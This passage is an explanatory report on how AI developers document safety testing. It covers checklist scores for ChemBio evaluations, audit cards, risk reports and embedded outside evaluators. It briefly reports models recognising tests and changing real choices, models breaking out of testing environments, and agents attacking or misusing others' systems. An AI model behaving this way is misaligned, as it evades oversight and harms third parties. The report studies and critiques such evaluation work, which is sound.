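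In October 2025, three of STREAM's creators used it to score that spring's reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, and asked each company's safety team to comment on the scores.

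None of the three companies documented its tests fully. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23 items at least partly, and Google's best met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of longer questions about biological risk. (The totals differ because some items don't apply to every test.)

The companies could fix some of this by copying one another. Of the 23 items in the overall tally, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. These included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had also criticized the last of these omissions in a 2025 analysis of evaluation reports.

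Some of the missing details changed what the results seemed to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, but not with people. Using human experts' scores from other published papers, Reed and colleagues found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts had answered a harder version of the test. Still, readers of Google's report would have learned only that the model was somewhat better than its predecessors, not that it could compete with specialists.

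OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no improvement between the two models. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation of the harder one. OpenAI could still have warned that the easier version might hide an improvement, as it did when it changed the format of the laboratory protocols test.

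Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons but didn't publish a sample, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the most sensitive details removed, such as the name of the pathogen. OpenAI had done this in an earlier study.

Their impression was that reports had become more detailed over time. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 supports this, but it also shows that one of the gaps has persisted. Anthropic reported a trial in which teams used the model on demanding biology tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, though no plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model hadn't reached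 Anthropic's next biology threshold, but he still wanted to know what number would have meant that it had.

### Long reports, short reports and no reports

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covered more companies in its July 2025 safety index. For the part on safety testing, it listed what seven developers had published about their leading models and how much space they gave to each subject:

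| Developer and model | Total pages | Everyday safety tests | Dangerous capabilities | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 10.5 | 36 | 2 |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 2 | 1 | None listed |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 | None | None | None listed |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 12.5 | 1 | None | None listed |
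| xAI, Grok 3 | No card found | | | |

Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but gave no figures. DeepSeek, Zhipu and xAI reported no tests of dangerous capabilities. Critics can examine only what companies publish, so most of the disputes over wording and missing arguments have concerned the companies that publish the most. These disputes alone don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI is worse than its competitors.

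Page counts are a poor measure of how well a reader can interpret a result. Anthropic spent 16 pages on biology and chemistry and OpenAI spent four, but Anthropic's best-documented test did no better on STREAM than OpenAI's test about laboratory protocols. Anthropic wrote more partly because it reported more than ten tests, including a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, a kind of test that STREAM doesn't cover.

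### What a high score can't show

Neither comparison measures whether a report is true. In a 2025 study, Staufer and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 card 0.89 out of 2 for thoroughness, slightly above the average of 0.86 for the 20 reports they examined. The score does not reflect that part of the card described an earlier checkpoint than most readers assumed.

STREAM would have helped with the o1 problem, since its checklist includes the exact version of the model tested. Its items on the number of questions and the margin of error would also have answered complaints about OpenAI's hallucination figure for Astra. But the current version of STREAM applies only to sets of questions about chemistry and biology. It doesn't cover honeypots, staff surveys or launch posts, so a developer could complete the whole checklist and still publish a misleading headline.

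A detailed report can also be wrong. Anthropic would normally earn credit on a checklist for reporting how it followed up its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, but the checklist wouldn't have revealed that one answer was miscounted.

Scoring involves judgement. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Google had compared Gemini with people in its biology and chemistry tests, while Reed and colleagues found no such comparison. The institute used an earlier version of the card, which may explain the difference. Scores can also vary a lot between documents from the same company. Staufer and colleagues rated four Google documents from 2024 between 0.56 and 1.44, so a single grade for Google would not describe them well.

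### Audit cards and changelogs

Staufer and colleagues proposed the audit card, a short account meant to help readers judge a test. It would state who did the testing, what access and time they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The testers would also justify their methods and acknowledge the limits of their findings. A developer could include all this in a section of its system card instead of publishing a separate document.

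Audit cards are a response to the complaint about sparse detail. Of the 20 reports in the study, 12 gave some information about the testers' expertise, but only 3 described the testers' backgrounds.

Some testers already publish much of this information under other names. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by reviewers at METR, opens with statements about access and redactions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept their conclusions. These disclosures help readers judge how far to rely on the review. A network of government AI institutes has also published advice for evaluators, including *What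 information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, Canada's industry department.

Changelogs address a different complaint, that developers alter published documents without telling anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both use them in recent system cards. They work well for minor corrections, such as fixing a mislabelled chart, but less well for embarrassing changes, such as Anthropic's reversal over Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

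A log attached to a system card doesn't cover the launch post, so it wouldn't have recorded OpenAI's launch-day changes to Astra's results. METR handled a similar problem better. When it revised its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both versions, with an appendix explaining how they differed.

### Separate risk reports

A risk report can supply the argument that Stein-Perlman found missing between a developer's scores and its verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a misalignment section of more than 60 pages, divided into eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also listed ways it might be wrong, such as underestimating how often its models recognise that they are being tested.

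This format makes it much easier for critics to dispute one claim while accepting the others, instead of arguing about whether the whole document sounds too confident. Anthropic can also use it to discuss models that it uses internally but hasn't released, which a system card for a new product may leave out.

The drawback is that the safety argument moves even further from the launch post. Someone who wants to know why Anthropic considers a model safe may now have to read the announcement, a system card of several hundred pages and a risk report published on a separate schedule. Most readers would benefit more from a short summary that includes the argument's weakest step than from another appendix.

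Outside reviewers have started to check these reports. SecureBio reviewed part of an earlier one as a pilot and is now reviewing the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons. METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 covered four developers. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, though this statement doesn't identify what they removed.

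### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to go further by embedding outside evaluators in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that the evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They could watch models during training, follow decisions about those models, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

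Having someone work in the developer's building for months addresses the complaint that outsiders have to take the developer's word. That person could find out which checkpoint a team tested, whether a filter was on, or why a result is missing from the final draft. Earlier outside testers sometimes had only a few days with a model.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

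This is a real change, because Anthropic had the right to block the earlier reviews. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed to it beforehand, on the old terms. The better terms followed a dispute. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

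Not every evaluator gets METR's terms, and CNA describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, investigate narrow subjects and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only those in the top tier also get employee-like access. If Anthropic writes in a future system card that "independent evaluators" examined a model, readers will need to know the tier to judge how much access and freedom to publish those evaluators had.

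METR's access has limits too, since it can't see customer data, the model's architecture or legally privileged information. The restriction on customer data protects people who never agreed to take part. The restriction on privileged information could matter in a dispute about wording, because a company's discussions with its lawyers about how to phrase a safety claim may be privileged. An embedded evaluator might then establish that a sentence was misleading but not learn whether anyone at the company had noticed.

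Altman had supported Amodei's proposal. By about 19 October, OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedding evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

### Who pays the evaluators?

METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies. Tom's Hardware reports that METR relies on donations from individuals and foundations and on support from public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

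Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is funding its work directly. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither source existed yet.

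A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company looks for in an evaluator. One requirement is independence, which rules out holding equity in Anthropic or depending on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this requirement depends on what counts as dependence. It is a large firm with many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's fees. But it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a harsh public report on Claude could hurt those sales. This gives readers a good reason to want the full terms of the contract, though it doesn't show that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient.

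Critics compare the arrangement to accountancy, where companies pay the firms that audit them, and some think only government regulation would be adequate. Even unpaid evaluators aren't fully independent while developers choose who gets access. There are also no agreed standards for what an embedded evaluator may see or must report, as Anthropic admits. METR has proposed standards that would have developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

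Readers can now compare a developer's claims with outside findings instead of relying only on the developer's own numbers. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A few days later, Anthropic concluded in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic couldn't be confident of this, given METR's estimate. The estimate was for a different internal model, though he thought the two were reasonably close in ability, and the disagreement isn't settled.

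### "Only as sound as the eval behind it"

Most safety testing still takes place inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026, so the quality of their tests matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

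Critics had been saying something close to this for years. It also usefully restates a common headline, "safer than its predecessor," as "scored better on our tests." The original wording suggests that the model behaves more safely everywhere, while the restatement prompts readers to ask which tests were used.

Anthropic's more specific advice addresses problems raised in several of the disputes. The company warns that refusal rates alone can mislead, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a refusal test while failing someone who needs help. Anthropic also wants developers to test whole conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. It recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting margins of error and documenting the settings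 so that others can repeat the test.

Small choices, such as the order of the possible answers or whether a test is multiple-choice, can change a result, as with OpenAI's virology scores for o3 and o1. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, draws on her scientific training to recommend asking what the researchers measured in each safety test and what claims that supports. Treated cells might contain less of a protein, for instance, because they make less of it or because they break it down faster. A low rate of bad behaviour can likewise have several causes, including the model detecting that it is being tested.

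*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that a recent Anthropic system card fell short in how it handled the model recognizing tests. It quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its automated audits, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how the model would otherwise have behaved. Without one, readers can't tell whether awareness of being tested slightly improved the good results or mostly produced them.

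OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some evidence about the size and direction of such effects, from a study of models that often reason about how a test works. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, since you would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. This is reassuring about one kind of behaviour, but OpenAI ran the study itself, and ignoring a warning is much less serious than sabotage. The study does show that counting how often a model notices a test isn't enough, because noticing can make its behaviour better or worse.

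Anthropic's guidance is only advice, and it mostly covers tests rather than the announcements that summarise them. A developer could follow every recommendation and still put its best number in the headline. Safety precautions can also limit testing. After its models broke out of several testing environments, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave them internet access. This was sensible, but for a while the company learned less about how its models behave online.

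### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the reports for 12 frontier model launches.

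Although he wrote the system cards, his stated complaint was about OpenAI's culture, not that its reports misled anyone. He wrote that as the company "sprints from one launch to the next", it wasn't taking the care he thought necessary. He objected especially to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. In his view, advanced AI needs protections more like those in aviation or nuclear power.

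Mint reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and wanted researchers, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to find a way to ensure that models "make safe choices when we aren't looking". Better documentation alone couldn't meet the second demand, because even a perfectly candid system card can describe only what the available tests can detect.

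OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The company had paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before. But some of those pauses came after its agents had attacked or misused other people's systems, which fits Robinson's complaint that OpenAI was fixing problems as they arose.
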